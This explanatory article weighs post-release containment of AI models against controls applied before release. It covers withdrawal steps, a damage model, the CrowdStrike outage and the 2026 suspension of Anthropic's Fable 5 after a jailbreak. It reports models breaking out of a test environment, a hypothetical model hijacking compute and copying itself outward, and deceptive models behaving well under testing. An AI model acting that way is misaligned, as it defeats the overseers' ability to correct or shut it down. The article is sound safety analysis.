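# Whether containing AI models after release can be relied on for safety

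## What does it mean to contain an AI model after its release?

Containing an artificial intelligence (AI) model after its release means taking steps to stop or limit the harm it does once people are using it. These steps include noticing the harm, deciding how to respond, and restricting the model, withdrawing it or shutting it down. Containment matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers test these models before release but sometimes withdraw them afterwards. For example, the US company Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in June 2026 after a government directive, according to the newsletter article *The Model You Downloaded*.

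Researchers and officials disagree about how far containment can be relied on for safety. Sceptics argue that it comes too late, misses too many copies and relies too much on companies and governments being willing to act, so safety has to depend on what developers do before release. Others reply that checks before release will sometimes fail, and that a developer who has practised withdrawing models can limit the harm when they do. Much of the dispute is about how much control anyone keeps over a model after its release.

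### How a model reaches the world

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls. Users send requests over the internet and get answers back, while the weights, the numbers that make the model work, stay on the servers. Hadley explains in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse of AI, that the developer can therefore update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who uses it for what. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls at Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, reports that all four companies tie access to authenticated accounts and can revoke it. Usage records can still be incomplete, since OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets some customers opt for no retention.

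Fully withdrawing a model may require more than one company to act, because several companies may host it. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's Claude models on their own clouds and set their own dates for retiring them.

An open-weight model is released as a file that anyone with enough computing power can download, run, alter and pass on, and nobody can recall it. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) left open-weight models out of their toolkit for responding to incidents with frontier models because they judged its restrictions largely unenforceable for such models. Cloud companies still have some leverage, since most large-scale use of AI runs on their machines. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies could detect a harmful deployment and cut it off. The companies could not do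 this for a copy running on someone's own hardware.

When weights are stolen, the developer has the least information to work with, since it may not know that a copy exists, let alone where it is. O'Brien and colleagues also consider a hypothetical case in which a model copies itself to outside machines without authorisation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why such copies are hard to find. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips on which AI runs), but only a few can run the finished model. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy. Even a government that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to other governments. A developer therefore controls a hosted model only as long as it keeps the weights secure.

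### The steps of containment

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the handling of an out-of-control AI system into detection, verification, response and recovery, a sequence close to the one that the US standards agency NIST recommends for computer security incidents. Splitting the response into its parts gives a chain of six steps:

1. **Detection.** Someone able to act notices the harm, through automated monitoring, customer complaints, outside testers or the press.
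2. **Verification.** Analysts check that the alarm is real and look for the cause. Some alarms are false and some come from authorised tests, and staff who see too many of these stop treating alarms as emergencies.
3. **Decision.** Someone with the authority to do so chooses a measure.
4. **Execution.** Engineers apply the measure, and customers who cannot do without the model switch to a substitute. This step can fail for technical reasons, which is why *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a rule that a deployment must never create dependencies that block rollback (a return to an earlier version) or emergency shutdown.
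5. **Removal of what remains.** Responders deal with surviving copies and with whatever the model set in motion. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might leave dormant clones on other devices, so that lifting the restrictions too early would restart the incident.
6. **Recovery.** The developer repairs the model, tests it, restores service or decides not to, and works out why nobody caught the fault earlier.

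*Deployment corrections* illustrates the steps with an invented case. A user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral, and the model, short of computing power, hijacks requests meant for other running copies of itself. Between one and two in the morning, about 15 per cent of all answers are unrelated to the question, and an hour later about 30 per cent are. Only one bad answer in ten reaches a person who can mark it as unsatisfactory, so the developer's automatic cut-off, set at 3 per cent unsatisfactory answers, trips only when nearly a third of all answers are bad. The cut-off suspends access for everyone except a few essential customers, and by five o'clock the security team has concluded that a hack has occurred. The chief executive is asleep, but the team's written plan allows its leader to order a full shutdown without her. Detection and verification take most of the four hours.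 The decision to shut down is quick because the team prepared for it, but in a real company it might take longer than either.

Writers often use "containment" for the isolation of a model during testing, which differs from containment after release. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, uses the word in the testing sense and treats containment as a discipline that any organisation can practise on its own infrastructure. Its main example is OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of a supposedly isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Gruetzemacher uses the word more narrowly, for the moment when responders halt an incident by cutting off the system's access to data centres, networks or electricity.

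### The toolkit

There are many smaller measures between doing nothing and switching a model off. O'Brien and colleagues list twenty, in five groups. Some of the examples below are theirs, and the rest were added to illustrate their definitions.

| Group | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Blocklist | OpenAI blocked access from Italy |
| | Allowlist | Emergency services keep access when others lose it |
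| Frequency | Cap on calls to other software | An AI agent may contact outside services only so many times an hour |
| | Cap on prompts | Each customer may send only so many requests an hour |
| | Cap on end users | The model stays open to a fixed number of people |
| | Cap on applications | Only a fixed number of products may run on the model |
| Features | Shorter context window | The model can take in less text at once and loses track of long tasks |
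| | Session resets | A conversation starts afresh after a set number of answers |
| | Limits on fine-tuning (extra training on selected data) | The developer retracts a version that a customer has trained further |
| | Output filtering | A classifier, a smaller AI system that screens answers, blocks computer code that looks like malware |
| | Removal of a capability | Retraining makes the model worse at designing pathogens |
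| | Global planning limits | One running copy may deal with only a few users |
| | Autonomy limits | The model answers questions but cannot carry out tasks |
| Uses | Ban on high-stakes applications | Customers may not put the model in self-driving cars |
| | Narrowing | A version for one task replaces the general model |
| | Tool limits | The model loses its access to the web |
| Shutdown | Full market removal | Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours |
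| | Powering off | The operator cuts electricity to the machines that host the model |
| | Decommissioning | The developer destroys the weights and related data |
| | Moratorium | The model stays offline until independent reviewers approve its return |

A developer can combine these measures and trigger them by hand or automatically. O'Brien and colleagues favour automation where a person would be too slow, such as in blocking instructions for a new pathogen before they reach a user. For novel problems they want human judgement as well. They caution that retraining usually steers a model away from dangerous answers without erasing the underlying ability, so a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards, may bring the ability back.

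Removing a model from the market entirely is technically routine. Developers regularly retire old models, and according to TecAdmin's guide for programmers, requests to a retired model fail or, for some Google models, go to a newer one. Removal is harder when people depend on the model. Microsoft could drop Tay, and Meta could drop its science model Galactica after three days, before many products depended on them. O'Brien and colleagues fear that companies will be less willing to pull a model that thousands of applications need.

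Taking a model off the market does not delete its weights. *On model weight preservation*, a comment on Anthropic's commitment to keep the weights of its models, argues that keeping them after an emergency shutdown could be reckless, because a thief or the model itself might get them out. Public statements do not always make clear whether a company has deleted a model or only withdrawn it. According to a reporter's note that thezvi reproduces in *AI #179 Part 2*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that the company had permanently deactivated its "rogue model", which need not mean that OpenAI deleted it.

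### Controls before release

Pre-deployment controls are the measures a developer applies before the public can use a model: tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, limited release, or a decision not to release or even train the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies as they stood in March 2025. A typical policy names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The company tests the model, trying to bring out its full abilities. If the model comes near the threshold, the company secures the weights more tightly and adds safeguards, and it halts release or development if the safeguards are not ready. METR, which evaluates AI models, found thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and measures against misuse in eleven. Eight set conditions for halting a release,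 and seven for halting development.

Companies used the stronger controls in the second half of 2026. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public. OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). In November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Its chief executive called this step proactive in an essay summarised in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

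The safety of open-weight models depends almost entirely on controls applied before release. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts two techniques among the most important: choosing the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material, and auditing the model with full access before deciding whether to publish it.

### The case against relying on containment

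The sceptical argument has three premises.

1. **Containment is too slow.** A model can do serious harm before people have detected it, verified it and agreed on a response. Ordinary software already fails this fast: in 2012 a fault in the trading system of the firm Knight Capital cost it $440 million in under an hour.
2. **Containment is too partial.** Withdrawal ends access to the copies that the developer controls. It does not reach downloaded or stolen weights, and it cannot recall information that users already have.
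3. **Containment depends too much on goodwill.** A company that pulls its model loses revenue and perhaps customers, while a less careful rival gains them. A government may lack the power to force the issue, or the wish.

**Conclusion:** safety must rest on pre-deployment controls.

The conclusion depends on two further assumptions. The first is that some harms are so large or so hard to reverse that a late or incomplete response is little better than none. If every harm were small and reparable, a slow withdrawal might be enough. The second is that controls before release work better than containment. The weakness of containment does not by itself show this. Some sceptics also doubt that testing and safeguards are enough, and draw a stricter conclusion. Barnett argues that governments should keep the ability to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, and *Technical Requirements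 for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise presents preventing training as a way to stop dangerous models from spreading.

### The case for practised withdrawal

The opposing argument starts from the limits of testing.

1. **Pre-deployment controls will sometimes fail.** Developers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and testing methods are immature.
2. **Much of the harm from a released model accumulates.** Each further day of access gives more people the chance to misuse it or to suffer from its faults.
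3. **A developer that controls a model can cut off access to it, and practice makes the cut faster and more certain.** Staff know the signs of trouble, someone has the authority to act, and customers have substitutes ready.

**Conclusion:** a practised ability to withdraw models caps the damage from any failure, including one that nobody foresaw.

O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons for expecting failures. Some dangers appear only when a model interacts with other systems or is used by inventive criminals. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it ends. A released model can also gain abilities as users find better ways to prompt it and connect it to new tools. A 2024 Tech Policy Press article makes a similar case, citing jailbreaks and unexpected abilities in models that had passed their developers' checks. It concludes that companies need defence in depth,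 meaning several layers of protection, none of which has to be perfect.

The claim that containment "caps" harm is stronger than its premises support. O'Brien and colleagues, who call prevention "the best cure", concede that once a user has obtained a pathogen design and shared it, containment of that incident has failed, and that restricting the model can only prevent the next one. Rehearsing a model's withdrawal therefore helps most against harms that build up over many uses, such as fraud or a long series of cyberattacks, and least against a single irreversible act. It also helps only if the developer still controls the model.

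### Three meanings of "rely on"

A developer could rely on containment as its **main protection**, releasing a model after light testing, watching what happened and withdrawing it if things went wrong. The sceptical premises are strong reasons against this policy, since the public would have no other protection from a serious fault.

Containment can be much less reliable if it serves only as a **backstop** to other controls. Nuclear power stations have emergency shutdown systems, but engineers still design the reactors so that they seldom need them. A backstop is worth having even if it often fails, provided that it does not fail for the same reasons as the other controls. That condition may be hard to meet for AI, because a model able to hide a dangerous ability from testers might also hide it from the staff who monitor its use.

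The remaining possibility is to treat containment as a **reason to release sooner**, without waiting for the last round of tests, because the company can always withdraw the model. This can increase the expected damage, which is *p* × *D*, where *p* is the chance that a dangerous model gets past the checks before release and *D* is the damage that follows if it does. Suppose that practised withdrawal halves *D*. If the company tests as carefully as before, the expected damage also halves. If its confidence in withdrawal leads it to test less and *p* doubles, the benefit disappears. If *p* more than doubles, the public is worse off than with no plan for withdrawal.

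O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that competition could tempt developers to play down dangers before release and so place "undue reliance" on corrections afterwards. They could not tell how strong the temptation was, because staff at leading companies had described delaying products to run safety evaluations, while press reports described companies rushing products to market.

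## How does the speed of containment limit the damage?

*D* is the damage that follows when a dangerous model gets past the checks before release. How much a practised withdrawal lowers *D* depends on how the harm builds up. If criminals use a model to steal the same amount every hour, stopping them in half the time halves the loss. If the harm doubles every day, stopping it in half the time can prevent far more than half the damage. If all the harm happens in the first minute, a faster response prevents none of it. A simple model illustrates how large these differences can be, using round numbers that are not estimates of any real harm.

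### A simple model of damage

The model has four quantities.

- *h* is the harm rate at the start, in units of harm per hour. A unit could be a thousand stolen dollars or one hacked computer.
- *T* is the time to containment, the hours between the start of the harm and the moment when someone stops it. It includes detection, verification, decision and execution, so a company that can switch off a model in a minute but needs a week to notice the problem has a *T* of a week.
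- *d* is the doubling time, the hours that a growing harm takes to double its rate.
- *q* is the share of the harm rate that survives containment, from 0 (the harm stops entirely) to 1 (nothing changes).

Suppose for now that containment is complete, so that *q* is 0. Steady harm then adds up to

*D* = *h* × *T*.

Growing harm has a rate of *h* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* hours. Adding up that rate from the start until containment gives

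*D* = (*h* × *d* / ln 2) × (2^(*T*/*d*) − 1),

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.69. A harm done in one stroke has a fixed size *S*, and *T* does not enter into it. With a starting rate of one unit an hour and a doubling time of one day, the totals are:

| Shape of the harm | Contained after 6 hours | Contained after 8 days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6 units | 192 units | 32 |
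| Doubling every day | about 6.6 units | about 8,800 units | over 1,300 |
| One stroke | *S* | *S* | 1 |

After six hours, the growing harm has caused barely more damage than the steady one, because six hours is only a quarter of its doubling time. After eight days, it has caused 46 times as much, and about half of its 8,800 units of damage occurred on the last day. The key quantity is *T*/*d*, the number of doublings that occur during the response.

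A developer in the middle of an incident may have little idea what the doubling time *d* is. If the harm doubles every two days, an eight-day response allows about 1,000 units of harm, and if it doubles every twelve hours, about 1.1 million. With a six-hour response, the totals are 6.3 and 7.2 units. A fast response therefore limits both the harm and the effect of misjudging its growth rate.

The formula overstates the damage from very long delays, since real growth slows when a scam runs out of new victims or a computer worm runs out of vulnerable machines. The figure of 1.1 million is therefore probably too high. The formula also treats all units as equal and leaves out the harm that withdrawal causes to customers who used the AI model for ordinary work.

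### When part of the harm survives

If copies of the weights or finished attack tools survive a withdrawal, containment immediately cuts the harm rate only to a fraction *q* of its previous level. If the remaining harm rate keeps doubling every *d* hours, it returns to its previous level after *d* × log₂(1/*q*) hours. When a tenth survives and the doubling time is a day, that takes about 80 hours, or 3.3 days. If containment stops 99 per cent of the harm, it takes about 6.6 days, and each further tenfold cut in *q* adds another 3.3 days.

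When the developer who waited six hours acted, the harm had reached 6.6 units. The surviving tenth does another 37 units of damage in the 3.3 days it needs to regain its old rate.

Speed also loses most of its value if the surviving harm keeps doubling. The rate of harm at any later time *t* is then *q* × *h* × 2^(*t*/*d*), which does not depend on the containment time *T*. A developer who acted after six hours and one who acted after eight days therefore face the same rate of harm once both have acted. Two weeks after the harm began, the total is about 57,000 units for the fast developer and about 65,000 for the slow one. Complete containment would have limited these totals to 6.6 and 8,800 units. Against this kind of harm, a developer gains more from containing the last copies than from acting sooner.

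Survivors that do not grow are less alarming, but their harm still adds up. At a tenth of a unit an hour, they do 876 units of harm in a year, compared with the 6 units that steady harm does before containment when containment takes six hours.

### Fewer bad releases or a faster response?

A developer can reduce the expected damage, *p* × *D*, by spending money on better tests and safeguards, which lower *p* (the chance of a dangerous release), or on shortening *T*. The table compares halving *p* with cutting *T* to a tenth. It assumes that *p* starts at 10 per cent and *T* at eight days, and that a harm done all at once causes 1,000 units of damage. The row in which a tenth survives includes all damage in the two weeks after the harm begins.

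| Shape of the harm | Expected damage now | With *p* halved | With *T* cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 19 | 9.6 | 1.9 |
| Doubling every day | 880 | 440 | 2.6 |
| Doubling every day, a tenth survives | 6,500 | 3,200 | 5,700 |
| One stroke | 100 | 50 | 100 |

Halving *p* halves the expected damage, however the harm unfolds over time. Cutting the containment time *T* from eight days to about 19 hours reduces the damage by more than half if the harm is steady, and by far more if it is growing, as long as containment is complete. The cut makes no difference if the harm happens all at once, and it reduces the damage by only about 12 per cent if a tenth of a growing harm survives containment. The gain also depends on the starting point. For growing harm that is fully contained, cutting *T* from eight days to 19 hours reduces the damage more than 300-fold, while cutting it from six hours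 to 36 minutes reduces the damage about elevenfold.

Many incidents cause both an immediate loss and a steady one, so *D* = *S* + *h* × *T*. Halving *p* saves half of the total loss, while the tenfold cut in *T* saves nine-tenths of only the steady part. Faster containment therefore saves more when the immediate loss is less than about 44 per cent of the total.

These comparisons leave out the cost of each investment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. If halving *p* were cheap and cutting *T* tenfold were very expensive, a developer might sensibly choose the tests even for steady harm.

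### Which harms have which shape?

**Fraud** comes closest to steady harm. Each swindle needs its own victim and its own conversation, and the number of criminals and usable bank accounts limits how many can run at once. Banks can sometimes freeze or return the money, so even a late response may undo part of the loss. The total could grow for a while if a successful trick spreads among criminals, and some of them would switch to another model if this one were withdrawn. This assessment is based on how fraud works rather than on loss figures, but it suggests that a faster response would considerably reduce the harm.

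**Cyber intrusion** does damage that fast containment can only partly limit. Attacks on one organisation after another add up much as fraud does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks from its models, has a "High" threshold that covers this danger by including models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. Inside a single network, an intruder may spread from machine to machine before copying the data, and withdrawing the model cannot recover data that has already been copied.

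Intrusion tools can also keep working after access to the model ends, because an exploit, a piece of code that uses a software flaw to break in, does not need the model that wrote it. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI gave the model only to vetted customers. If criminals had built such a collection, withdrawing the model would have stopped them adding to it, but the exploits they already had would have worked until software makers issued repairs and users installed them. *T* would then depend on the speed of repair as well as the speed of withdrawal.

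AI may speed up the defence too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI can help defenders find flaws, detect intrusions and respond to attacks at a new scale, while helping attackers steal credentials and exploit vulnerabilities faster. In the model, this both raises *h* and shortens *T*, so damage could rise or fall.

Self-spreading code is the clearest case of growing harm, since every infected machine can infect others. The doubling time may be much shorter than a day. If it is an hour, a six-hour response allows about 91 units of damage, compared with 6.6 if it is a day. The effect of withdrawing the model depends on whether the code still needs it. If each copy has to consult a hosted model to choose its next target, cutting off the model stops them all, and *q* is close to 0. If the model only wrote the code, the copies carry on without it, and *q*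 is close to 1. Containment then depends on the people who clean the infected machines, and the developer can do little more than prevent new versions.

A model that copied itself onto outside machines would raise the same problem, but its weights would be what spreads. OpenAI lists the ability to survive, replicate and resist shutdown as a research category, meaning a danger that it studies but does not yet track as closely as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

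**Help with a biological weapon** comes closest to causing all its harm at once. The attack may come months after the attacker's last request to the model, when they no longer need access. Withdrawing the model could still interrupt a project at an earlier stage. In its tests, OpenAI divides the making of a biological threat into five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists successful troubleshooting among the kinds of help that could enable a novice. Someone who needs such help for weeks might fail if access ends halfway, unless another model can provide it.

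Withdrawing a model sooner also reduces the number of people who get help from it at all. Suppose that a faulty model gives decisive help to a would-be attacker once in every thousand days of access, on average. Eight days of access carry a risk of about 0.8 per cent, and six hours a risk of about 0.025 per cent, the same 32-fold ratio as for steady harm. This reduction depends on the developer learning of the fault from something other than the attack, such as an outside tester's report of a jailbreak.

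### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A 2024 accident with ordinary software at CrowdStrike, a US security company, shows how far speed can help when a faulty product reaches many users at once. The company sells a program called Falcon that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released an update for Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and reversed it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The update crashed Windows because it contained 21 input fields where the program expected 20. A bug in CrowdStrike's automatic check for faulty updates let this one through. The company had also relied on a stress test in March and on the success of earlier updates.

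Only machines that received the update during those 78 minutes were at risk. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of the world's total. The disruption was still widespread because many of the affected businesses ran critical services. If the machines failed at an even pace, about 109,000 went down every minute.

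Reversing the update spared every machine that came online afterwards, but it did not repair those that had crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the first repairs were manual, and although some systems returned within hours, automated methods arrived only on 22 July. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers and experts to help. The number of Falcon's Windows installations online reached more than 97 per cent of its level before the update by the evening of 24 July, and about 99 per cent by the evening of 29 July. Recovery to that point took nearly eleven days, about 200 times as long as the faulty update had been live. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so recovery among the crashed machines must have been less complete. The remaining gap of about 1 per cent is hard to interpret, because CrowdStrike normally sees about that much variation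 from week to week.

The number of crashed machines fits the steady version of the model, with *h* at 109,000 machines a minute and *T* at 78 minutes, but the model leaves out repairs. Each machine kept causing losses until someone restored it, so the total damage was closer to the number of crashed machines times the average length of an outage. A shorter *T* would have reduced the number of crashes but not the time each repair took, which better repair tools would have shortened.

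The case also shows the value of a lower *h*. Reversing the update in eight minutes would have limited the failures to about 870,000 machines, assuming the same even pace. Sending the update to 1 per cent of the machines at first would have limited them to about 85,000, even with the full 78 minutes. CrowdStrike afterwards promised to release updates in stages, starting with a small test group, and by August it reported that new updates had to pass through successive groups before general release. An AI developer can similarly limit a model's release at first, which reduces the harm while staff work out what has gone wrong.

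CrowdStrike had two advantages that an AI developer may lack. A crashing computer is hard to overlook, whereas fraud or a stolen password can go unnoticed for a long time. CrowdStrike also controlled the channel that delivered its update, and a developer has similar control over a hosted model but not over an open-weight one. Withdrawing a hosted model is easier in one respect, because customers' machines don't need repair, but victims of an AI-assisted intrusion would still face a long clean-up.

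### Irremediable harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI considers whether harm can be undone when deciding which dangers deserve the closest attention. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, sets five criteria for a "tracked category", a type of capability that the company measures before release and prepares safeguards for. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new (impossible with the tools available before frontier AI) and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk meets the last criterion if its severe harms are felt at once, or if they become inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. The change log presents the explicit criteria as new in this version.

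The last criterion combines two properties that the damage model treats separately, being instantaneous and being irremediable. An instantaneous harm leaves no time for containment, but an irremediable one may build up slowly. Stopping it early can then prevent much of the damage, even though nobody can undo the part already done. AI self-improvement, which OpenAI tracks alongside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity, seems to be of the slower kind. The company describes the risk as a hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities that is "potentially irremediable". A long delay in detection would be especially damaging there, since the harm could grow while nobody was able to measure it.

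For tracked categories, OpenAI requires a model at the "High" threshold to have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" threshold to have them during development as well. Containment still has a role, because a developer can argue that monitoring makes a model safe enough if it stops malicious users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale and "within an acceptable time frame", which amounts to an upper limit on *T*.

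OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025 because the risks did not fit its criteria, and said that many of them needed society-wide solutions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that monitoring after release is often a better way to address manipulation, such as influence campaigns, than testing beforehand. One reason to agree, based on the damage model, is that an influence campaign usually needs many messages over time, so a developer that notices it early can still prevent much of its effect.

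Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. OpenAI kept applying the existing thresholds in the meantime. It rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, and gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating in November. OpenAI appears not to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the April 2025 text, with its criterion of instantaneous or irremediable harm, seems to be the current one.

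## How fast have hosted models been withdrawn?

Public records show the actual time to containment, *T*, in only a few cases. The best documented is Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) described it as apparently the first time the US government had made a company take a commercial AI product offline. Two smaller corrections, by OpenAI and xAI in 2025, allow a rough comparison.

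### From release to directive

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend software against attack. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards and was open to the public. The safeguards mattered because Anthropic considered the underlying model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

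Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models. It promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

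Accounts of the next few hours come mostly from unnamed people on each side, and they differ. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a Wall Street Journal report that these efforts lasted nearly 24 hours. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time, cited a "national security threat" without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Another source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and officials had not objected. The official's account and the Anthropic source's are compatible if the earlier talks concerned the jailbreak and officials first called it a national security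 threat in the 1 pm call.

The 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 pm with both models still online. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, under the government's export-control powers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the directive required a licence to supply either model to anyone outside the United States or any foreign citizen inside it. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, explaining that the order took effect at once and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

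The government seems to have wanted the models taken offline. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising this would have to happen, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### How long the switch-off took

Willison (2026), a blogger, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until it stopped answering. The outage-tracking website IsDown (2026) kept a copy of Anthropic's notice, and Pingoru, another such website, kept the one from Amazon's cloud business, AWS (*Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). These sources and Anthropic's statement give the following times for the evening of 12 June.

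| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the directive |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:01 pm | Willison can still use Fable 5 in Anthropic's own products |
| 9:26 pm | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions |
| 9:57 pm | Fable 5 answers Willison's script for the last time |
| 9:59 pm | The next request fails, with a message recommending the older Claude Opus 4.8 |

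Willison's account lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive. The engineering may have taken much less time, since Anthropic's leaders were still arguing with officials after the order arrived. Willison tested only one account, so other customers may have lost access a little earlier or later, although Axios also reported that access ended at about 10 pm. Anthropic announced the suspension more than an hour before it took full effect, so a company's announcement can be a poor measure of when a withdrawal is complete.

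Nobody has published when the last cloud customer lost access. AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access, but did not say when it had finished. Pingoru still listed the incident as open 70 minutes later, but this does not show whether anyone could still use the models. Other companies also had to withdraw access. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in its coding assistant, Copilot, on 12 June, and Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* announced the same for customers who reached the model through its service. Neither gave a time. The 4 hours and 38 minutes therefore covers only Anthropic's own service, and the complete withdrawal may have taken longer.

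### Which step took longest?

Noticing the weakness took at most about two and a half days, from the release on 9 June to Jassy's conversations on 11 June. It probably took less, because Amazon had already told Anthropic by then. The directive came about a day after the government first learned of the jailbreak. If the decision period started with Amazon's warning to Anthropic instead, the decision took longer and the noticing took less time, but neither company has said exactly when that warning came. Together, noticing and deciding took about three days, and the switch-off took less than five hours.

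Access ended after about three and a half days. Under the damage model from the previous section, if criminals had used the jailbreak from the day of release and the harm had doubled every day, an instant switch-off at 5:21 pm would have reduced the damage by about 14 per cent. A decision one day earlier would have reduced it by about 55 per cent.

This calculation is hypothetical, since no public evidence shows that anyone used the jailbreak to cause harm. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. According to Financial Express, the news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group was already using the method, but Semafor could not say what evidence they had. Anthropic replied that it blocks use of its products from inside China and that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

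### The quarrel over severity

The government said it was concerned that the jailbreak gave access to dangerous hacking abilities. An administration official told Axios on 12 June that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Officials did not consider other companies' models a comparable threat because none reached the level of Mythos. The official who described the models' return said the government also ran its own tests, but Axios did not report any results. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

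Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow, essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. The flaws Fable 5 found this way were few, minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, added to the first statement that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

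Some outside experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask and that the government's response was out of proportion to the findings. Other security experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same weakness.

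Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what a more determined user could have extracted with the same technique, because Anthropic tested the other models only on the tasks in the report. The government was worried about the stronger abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of them, but it has a stake in the dispute, as does the government, which is defending its own order. Anthropic's account of this jailbreak has more support in the published evidence, because the government has not made a comparable technical case in public.

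The two sides also had no agreed scale for measuring severity. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can do.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the technique helps with.
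- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can learn the technique.

Amazon's technique, as Anthropic describes it, would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, since asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws takes little skill. A shared scale could shorten the decision step, but it would not have settled this dispute by itself, since the two sides disagreed about what the jailbreak made possible.

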